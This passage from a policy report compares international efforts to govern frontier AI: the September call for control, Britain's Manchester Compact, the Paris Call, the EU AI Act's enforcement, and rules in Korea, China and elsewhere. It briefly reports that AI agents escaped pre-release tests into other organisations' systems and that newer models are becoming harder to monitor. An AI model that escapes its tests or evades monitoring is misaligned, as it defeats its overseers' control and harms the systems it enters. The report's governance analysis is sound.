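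UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call the day it launched and repeated its request to explore an institution. In the same statement, he welcomed a brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI safety and loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

### Why the leaders did not ask for a pause

A pause was under discussion when the leaders wrote their text. Elon Musk, like Amodei and Altman, had called for slower development earlier in September, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have gone further and asked for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

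Støre and Stubb asked for risk management instead. Infocom reports that they wanted rules and oversight that would still let people use the technology. Stubb said that neither of them took a doomsday view of AI and that its benefits for medicine, productivity and access to information could far outweigh its harms if people used it properly. He said he was particularly worried about biological weapons made with AI's help, cyberattacks by AI agents, and the use of autonomous systems in lethal attacks.

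Diplomacy is probably another reason the call did not ask for a pause. Stubb hopes that the United States and China will eventually join, and he argued that some safeguards would serve both countries' interests. Neither is likely to accept a pause while competing with the other. Asking for a pause might also have driven away some of the current signatories. The United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Kazakhstan all want AI investment, and they can endorse testing without asking anyone to stop building.

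This choice means that if tests showed a model to be dangerous and no known safeguard worked, the text would give the leaders a procedure for meeting but no agreed position on whether development should stop.

### Who signed and who stayed out

The first list has 22 names. Finland's president and prime minister, Petteri Orpo, both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, so the list represents 20 countries. The Finnish presidency gives the same number in its announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission, and Infocom wrote of 22 countries. Both probably counted signatures rather than countries.

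| Group | Countries on the first list |
|---|---|
| EU members | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Spain |
| Other European countries and Türkiye | Iceland, Moldova, Norway, Türkiye |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Kazakhstan, Singapore |
| The Gulf | Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| The Americas | Canada |

Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and heads of state or government signed for the others. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes all the signatories as arguably middle powers and notes that they include both democracies and non-democracies. They span several regions, but most of Asia and all of Latin America are missing, even though Brazil and Chile are working on AI laws.

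Only eight of the EU's 27 member states signed. Von der Leyen's signature matters because the Commission enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, but it does not commit the other 19 governments. France, Italy and Poland did not sign, nor did Sweden, the only Nordic country missing from the list.

The statement remains open to other leaders, but there is little sign that the group grew quickly. In October, Chatham House still described it as 20 countries and the EU. France was not among the first signatories. Hindustan Times, The Jakarta Post and Stanciuc all list it as absent. In November, France signed the Paris Call with Norway and Finland, a different text that is easy to confuse with the statement.

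The large states that stayed out have different positions, and some have not explained theirs. The United States rejects global governance of AI in any form. China is more open to the idea. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that states should form "a consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", according to The Irish Times. Beijing therefore does not object in principle to international oversight. It may object to a text that a small group wrote and then asked others to sign, since Fu also criticised "exclusive small circles" in technology. However, he aimed that remark at Pax Silica.

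Britain's absence is the most surprising, because it started the summit series and has one of the leading AI security institutes. A day after the launch, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly that Britain would be an "honest broker" in a divided world and announced an AI partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure (ABC Color, *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"*, 2026). A government that hopes to mediate between Washington and everyone else has a reason not to sign a text that Washington opposes. But Burnham has not given this as his reason, and Canada, Germany and Australia signed despite their close ties to the United States.

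Japan has come closest to explaining its caution. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that after a meeting in Paris in November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi supported more exchanges on how to assess risks but stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. The Jakarta Post and Infocom list India, Italy and Poland among the absentees but don't explain their absence.

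These absences weaken the signatories as a coalition of customers and as a diplomatic bloc. Of the G20's 19 member countries, only Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye signed. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries to sign.

### Critics of the call

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thinks the leaders have misidentified the problem. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, welcomed the wish to prevent harm but said that society was losing control of companies, not of a technology. Negotiating a global agreement would take years, he said, while the companies carried on. According to cash.ch, he said the EU and the US government could instead enforce existing European legislation and laws against hacking now, and hold developers liable. If executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions, he argued, the irresponsible behaviour would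 soon end.

Spielkamp has a good point about time, since the leaders set no deadlines. Existing law can also be enforced without a new agreement, and Clayton, the head of Trump's task force, shares Spielkamp's confidence in it. But enforcement works best where laws are already strong, and most signatory countries have no binding rules for frontier models. Punishment after the event is also a weak defence against a biological attack or a loss of control, which could cause more harm than any company could pay for. Testing and incident reports are meant to catch such dangers earlier. The European Commission could pursue these measures while enforcing existing law, and nothing in the call gives it an excuse to delay enforcement.

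Critics in Norway have attacked the call's lack of force. Morten Goodwin, an AI professor, told the public broadcaster NRK that it had no real power (Eriksen 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). This is true of the text, and its organisers have not claimed otherwise. Stubb said it was meant to build momentum for wider participation. Støre wants the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency to take up the issue because he thinks they can hold more focused discussions than the UN. Chatham House calls the statement "just a call to action" but says it may be a sign that middle powers are building the networks they need to coordinate.

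Whether Goodwin or Stubb proves right therefore depends on what the signatories do next. They could have made the call stronger without the United States, for example by promising to write pre-deployment testing into their own laws by a set date.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Burnham wants to reach the United States and China through the G20, whose members are 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. He told the General Assembly that during the 2008 financial crisis, small G20 working groups agreed on principles that each country then put into practice. He proposed doing the same for AI, with global principles and standards that would give governments the transparency and access they need. The proposal followed a meeting on AI that King Charles had convened the week before.

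He gave the plan a name and more detail on 30 November, in an appearance before the House of Commons Liaison Committee. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* sets out the four safeguards in the proposed Manchester Compact:

- Humans stay in control of AI systems and can identify problems and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts can assess how well companies manage the risks.
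- AI benefits the public, including through science and medicine.

Burnham told the committee that the world was nearing a "tipping point" at which AI could develop itself with little or no human involvement. The UK AI Security Institute said it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, but that capabilities could outrun human oversight on the current path. Burnham also cited a cyberattack on Britain's welfare department, which the government is treating as AI-enabled, although investigators have not established who was responsible. He said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

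The compact and the Norwegian-Finnish call overlap heavily on incident reports and independent assessment. The main difference is that Burnham's four safeguards do not include a new international body. On the 2008 model, each government would apply the agreed principles at home. This makes the plan easier to reconcile with the American view that a country's own representatives should regulate AI, but it would also give other governments less power to check whether a country was keeping its commitments.

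When The Economist asked Burnham whether Britain could get the United States and China to agree on supervising AI, he replied that "as I sit here today, that feels challenging", but said governments had to aim for global agreement because the risks would otherwise intensify. Hornung, in *Burnham*, also reports that British sanctions will keep Russian president Vladimir Putin away from the Manchester summit, although Russia is a G20 member. The G20 works by consensus, so any one of these governments could block a strong text or insist on a weak one. The United States has already signed a weak text, the New Delhi summit's AI declaration, which requires almost nothing.

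The G20 includes countries that the September call did not reach, among them India, Japan, Brazil, France and Italy. Even a modest agreement among them would cover more users and more of the world's economy than the Norwegian-Finnish group does. The negotiations could also be useful without American support if the other members agreed on common tests and reporting forms.

Technical standards will be the earliest evidence of whether the plan has substance. IBTimes UK reports that the AI Security Institute should publish proposed international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. The Manchester leaders' summit will follow on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Britain has also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan,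 has said that the government is considering a law on reporting serious incidents, and EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) also mentions plans for legislation and new cybersecurity reviews. A reporting law would strengthen Burnham's position abroad, because Britain could ask others to adopt a duty it already imposed.

### France's Paris Call

French president Emmanuel Macron brought companies and governments together in one agreement, which the Élysée published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It came out of a meeting on 9 November 2026 that about 50 people attended in Paris or by video, and that continued discussions from the G7 summit in Évian in June. The Paris Declaration of the same month on the Dutch government's website appears to be the same document.

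Six countries signed the Paris Call: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies that also signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. LawZero, the AI safety organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, supports the text. Some early reports mention seven companies because seven sent executives to the meeting.

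The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended, as did US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but their countries are not among the six signatories. Five of those six had already signed the September call, so France is the only new government. Besides France, the Paris Call adds companies and more detailed commitments. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes most of these commitments.

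| Subject | What the signatories promised |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | A common framework for assessing risks, including cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control |
| Publication | Non-sensitive results in standard formats, in a shared public repository |
| Incidents | Better early warnings and reports, and a study of a dedicated international mechanism |
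| Whistleblowers | Secure, confidential channels that governments will set up |
| Developers' duties | Public information on capabilities, limits and known risks, access for independent experts, ways to shut models down and stronger internal oversight |
| Liability | Clearer responsibility for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders |

The evaluation framework would use the work of an existing international network of government testing bodies. The public repository could especially help countries without their own testers, since they could compare models using results in the same format. But someone has to decide which results are too sensitive to publish, and a developer with a commercial interest in secrecy may interpret that exception broadly.

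The promise on liability partly meets what AlgorithmWatch wants. Companies would have a stronger reason to prevent a disaster if they knew that victims in other countries could sue them. But so far policymakers have promised only to clarify who is responsible, and they would need to change national laws to give victims new rights.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the Paris Call is too weak. Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits, so the signatories have not agreed on a level of danger at which a developer must stop. Libnanews adds that the Élysée's announcement includes no timetable or sanctions. A company could keep its promise to build a shutdown mechanism but decide never to use it.

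Macron answers that all the participants made commitments and that safety depends on each of them. The Paris text is new in that developers and governments accepted different duties in the same document. The French presidency calls it the first text to combine company commitments in support of an international response to the risks of the most advanced models. That claim needs qualifying because companies had already made pledges at Seoul in 2024.

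CeSIA's criticism is hard to answer on enforcement, but the commitments are specific enough for outsiders to check some of them. In a year, anyone will be able to see whether the public repository exists and whether OpenAI and Anthropic have put results in it.

A more serious weakness is that neither Google, Meta nor any Chinese developer signed. The heads of Google and Meta had signed Trump's similar, equally voluntary accord six weeks earlier. The two companies may have objected to the extra French commitments on publication and shutdown, or preferred not to join an international text that the United States had not signed.

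### Canada's coalitions and the Norwegian follow-up

Canada has signed both the September call and the Paris Call. It also aims more broadly to reduce its dependence on the two leading AI powers. In an autumn speech at Chatham House, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, set out a vision of secure, democratic technology and called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build AI as well as govern it.

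A coalition that builds and governs AI together has an advantage over one that only regulates, because its members get shared computing power or jointly developed models in return for accepting common rules, and they have models of their own to test. But limiting membership to "like-minded" and "democratic" countries would exclude some useful partners, such as the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which signed the September call. Canada would then need separate groups for different purposes, which may be why Solomon spoke of coalitions in the plural.

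Norway has focused on turning its call into practical work with its neighbours. On 12 November, Narayan and the Norwegian digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Oslo. The ministers agreed to explore six areas of cooperation, including computing infrastructure, defence and research. The area most relevant to frontier safety is an exchange between the UK AI Security Institute and AI Norway on testing and evaluation methods and the risks of advanced systems, in which the two countries' cybersecurity agencies would take part.

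The ministers also want to find ways for "UK and Norwegian initiatives to reinforce cooperation" in international forums. This connects the September call to Britain's G20 plans, though Britain did not sign the call. The two governments may be dividing the work, with Norway gathering willing countries and Britain negotiating with reluctant ones. The statement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law, and the cooperation depends on available resources, but two testing bodies can begin sharing methods without a treaty.

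Norway will also chair Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027. Micaelsen told ministers in Copenhagen on 6 November that the safety of the most advanced models would be his main priority, and his ministry said that Norway would follow up the September call, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The chairmanship gives Norway a regular forum that includes Sweden and Lithuania, which were not on the first list of signatories. In a statement adopted at the same meeting, the ministers said that the region relied too heavily on a few providers of critical digital services. They proposed closer cooperation on buying cloud connections and protecting undersea cables.

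### The plans compared

None of the plans creates a binding rule, and only the Geneva and Manchester events have fixed dates for world leaders or delegations to meet.

| Initiative | Members | Main demands | Legal force | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Mandatory testing before release, shared incident reports, a possible international institution | None | None set; open to new signatories |
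| Manchester Compact | None yet; Britain is proposing it to the G20 | Human control, transparency and incident reports, independent assessment, public benefit | None; still a proposal | Draft standards due before the Miami summit in December 2026; Manchester summit on 27–28 November 2027 |
| Paris Call | 6 countries and 10 companies | Common evaluations, public results, shutdown mechanisms, clearer liability | None | None set; open to new signatories |
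| Canada's coalitions | No fixed membership | Joint building and governing of AI by like-minded countries | None; still a proposal | None set |
| UK-Norway statement | 2 countries | Exchange of testing methods, more compatible governance | None; the text rules out legal obligations | None set; regular contact |
| Norway's Nordic-Baltic programme | Nordic and Baltic countries | Frontier safety as the main priority, follow-up to the September call | None | Norway's chairmanship in 2027 |
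| Geneva AI summit | Participants in the international summit series | "Trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI" as one of two priorities | No text yet | 21–22 June 2027 |

The Geneva summit comes five months before Manchester, so it is the earlier chance to put the September requests to a wider group. Switzerland was not among the call's first signatories, so it can present itself as neutral, much as Britain does. Like Britain, it may have to drop mandatory testing and the international institution to get American and Chinese signatures. If it keeps those demands, the governments that already support them could agree on definitions and deadlines in Geneva, and Burnham would have a detailed text to take to the G20.

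## Which countries outside the United States have binding rules for frontier AI?

The European Union has the most extensive binding rules for companies that build frontier models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine those that break them. South Korea has a narrower law with very small penalties. China regulates AI services offered to its public, with an emphasis on content. Japan, Britain and Canada rely mainly on guidance and voluntary testing. Brazil and Kenya have drafted bills that would apply to model developers but have not passed them.

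### What the EU requires of developers

The AI Act applies to every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and calls these companies providers. AGORA's *EU AI Act* contains the original wording, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that lawmakers' July 2026 changes left this rule in place.

Every provider must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. A provider based outside Europe must also appoint a representative there, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). Free, open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless they fall into the stricter category described below. The duties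 began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

So far these are mostly duties of transparency. The safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", a legal category for models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Their providers must notify the Commission and, under Article 55 of the Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reprints, do four more things:

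- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks that come from developing, selling or using it
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay
- protect the model adequately against cyberattacks

A model falls into this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, unless the provider can persuade the European Commission that it doesn't pose systemic risks. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* adds that the Commission will publish a list of these models and can change the criteria as the technology develops. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, according to its *General FAQ*.

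A computing threshold is practical because a company can estimate how much computation it will use before training ends, so it knows early which duties will apply. But the threshold is a rough measure of danger, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with less computation. The power to designate smaller models partly makes up for this. The EU threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers some models that are no longer at the frontier.

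The Act is less clear about models that nobody outside the company can use yet. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. But Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development. In the July incidents, AI agents got out of tests and into other organisations' systems. A developer could argue that an escape like this during a pre-release test falls under the exclusion, and the Commission could reply that the test had become a real-world one. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such a dispute.

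### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify what counts as an adequate evaluation or risk assessment. The voluntary 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides that detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

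The safety chapter covers dangers including major accidents, loss of control, and help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its methods include "human uplift" tests, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Schwab and colleagues found such tests in only one other document, the UK AI Security Institute's account of its own methods. The code also includes an obligation not to proceed in some cases of loss-of-control risk. That goes further than the Paris Call or Trump's accord with company leaders, but the code sets no capability threshold for when the obligation begins.

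Signing the code makes it easier for a company to show that it complies. A signatory can rely on the code as evidence that it meets Article 55, while a company that does not sign must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying, according to the text of the Act published by Mishcon de Reya. Neither route gives the full legal protection that comes from following an official European standard, and no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties but more room to argue about what they mean in practice.

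Under both routes, the company does most of the checking. Article 55 legally requires providers to test their models but does not require an outside evaluator, although the leaders who signed the September call for control wanted independent evaluation. Providers also do not need the Commission's permission before they release a model.

### The AI Office's powers and first cases

The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on other AI systems. The Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can:

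1. demand documents and information from a provider
2. evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary
3. require the provider to reduce a risk
4. restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it
5. impose a fine

*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a company for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model, even if the model is safe.

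Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects orders to correct a problem to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He argues that having to stop using a system until someone can prove that it complies could be more disruptive than a single fine. This is plausible for frontier developers because their models become outdated within months.

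The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's firm is probably the better source because it represents model providers in the EU. One set of requests concerned security, external evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, though its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks about compliance.

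The Commission spoke more sharply after the incidents with AI agents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents. The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

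*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow these questions with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. They also wanted the EU to develop its own ability to verify what companies declare about their computing use and test results.

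The letter identifies the main weakness in enforcement. As of late November, the Commission's only known actions against frontier developers were requests for information. A regulator that has had its powers for less than four months has good reason to gather evidence first. But if it can't check the answers, it will struggle to use its stronger powers, because a company could challenge a recall or fine based on poor evidence. Schwab and colleagues cite research finding that the AI Office has too few resources for its task.

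Some evidence may come from inside the companies. Help Net Security describes a channel for employees and contractors to report violations anonymously, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. The public has a separate complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the EU's AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, a category that depends on what a system is for, but not the duties for general-purpose models. News that the EU had delayed its AI rules was therefore misleading about the position of frontier developers.

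The duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, will now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices will follow on 2 August 2028, a delay of twelve months. Nothing already in force was rolled back, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide that lists eleven changes. Lawmakers explain in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

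Other parts of the Omnibus make the Act stricter. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Providers may still develop the underlying technical capability, because the ban applies to what they put on the market.

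The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's chatbot. Previously, a national authority could have supervised the chatbot while the AI Office supervised the underlying model.

Lawmakers slightly weakened the frontier rules by removing the Commission's power under the original Act to give a code of practice general validity throughout the EU, which could have extended the code to companies that had not signed it. They removed the power on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect. The Commission can still enforce Article 55 against every company it covers, but it can no longer use general validity to turn the code's detailed commitments into common rules.

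### South Korea's narrower law

Among the jurisdictions in the study by Schwab and colleagues, South Korea is the only other one with binding, economy-wide duties that apply to providers of general-purpose models. Its Framework Act on AI, often called the AI Basic Act, dates from January 2025, and a government decree added the details a year later. The law requires "AI business operators", which include both model developers and companies that deploy AI, to assess and manage risks.

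South Korea's strictest duties apply only to state-of-the-art models that were trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and meet a test of how severe their effects could be. In the EU, crossing a lower computing threshold is normally enough. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would count as a systemic-risk model in the EU but fall outside the Korean category.

The Korean law is also less specific about dangers. It covers critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but does not name loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction. It creates no channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Korea's financial regulator asks financial companies, through voluntary guidelines, to report AI incidents immediately, but these guidelines do not apply to model developers as such. In July 2026 the government was consulting on a further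 notice for operators of the most powerful models, which could close part of this gap.

Penalties are the biggest difference. The Korean Act caps administrative fines at 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is too small to change a frontier developer's release plans. The law's influence will depend more on whether companies want good relations with the Korean government and access to Korean customers.

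### China's rules for public services

China, like the United States, hosts frontier developers, so it can regulate them directly. Its main rules for generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. They cover services that companies offer to the public in China and exclude research and internal use.

A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Providers must also use lawful training data, respect intellectual property and keep generated content in line with "core socialist values". The authorities can block a foreign service that breaks the rules.

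These rules give the Chinese government more control over a release than the AI Act gives the EU, because officials can examine a service before it reaches the public. But the rules deal mainly with content, data and political stability. They contain no computing threshold and don't require companies to test for loss of control. A Chinese company could satisfy them with a model that refuses to discuss banned political subjects but has dangerous abilities in biology or hacking.

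### Japan, Britain and Canada

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 does not bind frontier developers in practice. It calls on companies to cooperate with government policy and allows the government to investigate harmful cases and give advice, but it imposes no fines. Schwab and colleagues identified 25 Japanese provisions relevant to general-purpose AI and found none of them in binding law.

Companies in Japan may face more pressure than the legal form of the rules suggests. An expert told the researchers that businesses understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The government can also apply pressure as a buyer. A 2026 procurement guideline requires suppliers of generative AI to the government to complete check sheets on testing, and officials check a system again after a major model update. A developer that does not sell to the government can avoid these conditions.

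Britain has more rules than Japan, but none of the twelve binding British provisions in the study places a duty on providers of general-purpose models. All twelve come from the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The AI Security Institute tests advanced models with their developers' agreement, but it has no legal mandate, so it cannot require companies to hand over models or fix problems the institute finds. Developers also have no duty to report incidents, though ministers are considering a law that would require it.

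Canada also has a testing institute without enforcement powers. An expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said that Canada's voluntary code on generative AI has little weight because the main frontier developers have not signed it. The expert did not expect Canada to adopt a general AI law and attributed this to the government's focus on commercial growth. Yet Canada signed the September call for mandatory testing.

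### The bills in Brazil and Kenya

Brazil's general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would require providers to assess the risks of their systems and report serious incidents by a deadline that regulators would set. The bill has been before the legislature for more than three years. Brazil already has binding AI rules for courts and elections, but they apply to judges' use of AI and to people who distribute synthetic campaign material, not to the companies that build the models.

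Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, published in February 2026, would also place mandatory duties on providers. It would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers and have a regulator accredit independent auditors. If it passes, Kenya will have a stricter law than Britain or Japan but will still need staff and technical expertise to enforce it. Chile and Nigeria have also drafted bills with mandatory duties for providers, but neither has become law. Two Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form.

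### The twenty-jurisdiction mapping

Schwab and colleagues compared AI policies by examining individual provisions, rather than counting laws and strategies as most comparisons do. This allowed them to distinguish documents that only mention a danger from those that require someone to deal with it. They covered the EU and nineteen countries and territories: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

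Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources in each jurisdiction for rules in four areas. For each rule, they recorded who it applied to, what it required, when it applied, whether it was binding and what happened to those who broke it. If a complete search found nothing in one of the areas, they recorded a confirmed absence. An outside expert then checked the findings for each jurisdiction. The dataset contains 382 provisions from 101 documents, and 205 confirmed absences.

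| Area | Provisions found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing systemic risks | At least one in 16 jurisdictions | 46% of provisions place the duty on a public authority, and fewer than a third apply before release |
| Evaluating models and verifying claims | 136 | Only 6 are in binding law, and 90 allow or require self-assessment |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | 183, including 127 prohibitions | 56% of the prohibitions do not mention how anyone would detect a breach |
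| Reporting serious incidents | 27 | Only 3 set both a deadline and a penalty |

Only 85 provisions, or 22% of the total, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of them, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea 8, while half of the jurisdictions have none of their own. None of the binding provisions in Brazil or the United Kingdom apply to model developers. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that can evaluate AI models, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on the results. Outside the EU, no provider is legally required to report serious AI incidents.

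The researchers also conclude in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. In their detailed results, however, they count two such duties: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act. The wording of Article 30 may explain the discrepancy. It tells companies to make an effort to have "high-impact" AI certified before they offer it, and "high-impact" refers to sensitive uses such as health care, not to frontier capability. Korea therefore has a binding law about evaluation, but its duty is much weaker than the EU's.

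The researchers based their four areas partly on the AI Act, so the EU was always likely to score well on coverage. This bias matters less for the finding about legal force, because whether a provision is binding does not depend on how well it matches the EU's approach. The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions to cover different regions and levels of influence, so the percentages do not describe the world as a whole.

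The number of provisions is a poor measure of strength, since a single strict duty counts once and a long advisory document can count many times. The data cover written rules but not their enforcement, so Japan may look weaker than it is in practice. They also exclude defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished rules. The analysis of documents in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean relied on AI-assisted translation and expert checks. The data end three days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, so they don't show how the EU has used those powers.

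### One release in five markets

Suppose an American developer trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and wants to release it in the EU, South Korea, Japan, Britain and Canada. The model is state of the art and meets South Korea's test for severe effects. The table leaves out laws that apply to every business, such as those on data protection, fraud and consumer rights.

| Market | Before release | After release |
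|---|---|---|
| EU | Notify the Commission; appoint a representative; prepare documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model | Keep managing risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; answer the AI Office's requests, give it access for evaluations and carry out its orders |
| South Korea | Assess and reduce risks; set up a risk-management system; appoint a local representative if the company is large enough in Korea | Keep managing risks and give the government the results; no duty under the AI law to report serious incidents |
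| Japan | No binding duty specific to frontier models; complete testing check sheets if selling to the government | Government suppliers face new checks after major updates and are expected to report incidents; others have no binding duty to report |
| Britain | No binding duty specific to frontier models; may let the AI Security Institute test the model | No binding duty to report incidents; online safety law may apply if the company runs a service it covers |
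| Canada | No binding duty specific to frontier models; may follow the voluntary code | No binding duty to report incidents |

The developer could do much of the EU and Korean work once, since both laws require it to assess and reduce risks. It would need to present the results differently, because the EU expects it to consider loss of control and weapons, which the Korean law does not mention. It might apply the same safeguards in the other three markets, depending on cost and how easily it can vary the model between countries.

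If the AI Office then found a serious flaw, it could order the company to fix the model or take it off the EU market. Britain's institute could only tell the company about the same flaw and ask for a change. Customers in Canada and Japan would benefit if the developer corrected the model everywhere, but neither government could require this under its own AI law. If the company had to report an incident to the EU, it would have no equivalent duty to tell the Canadian government, even if the same fault had affected Canadian users.

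## Which international bodies are being built without American leadership?

In July 2026, China and 28 other countries agreed to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. WAICO is mainly a development organisation. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel to supply evidence on AI and a regular meeting for governments to discuss it. The Council of Europe has written a treaty on AI and human rights, but it is not yet in force. None of these initiatives can test a frontier model or penalise its developer.

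### Who joined the Shanghai organisation

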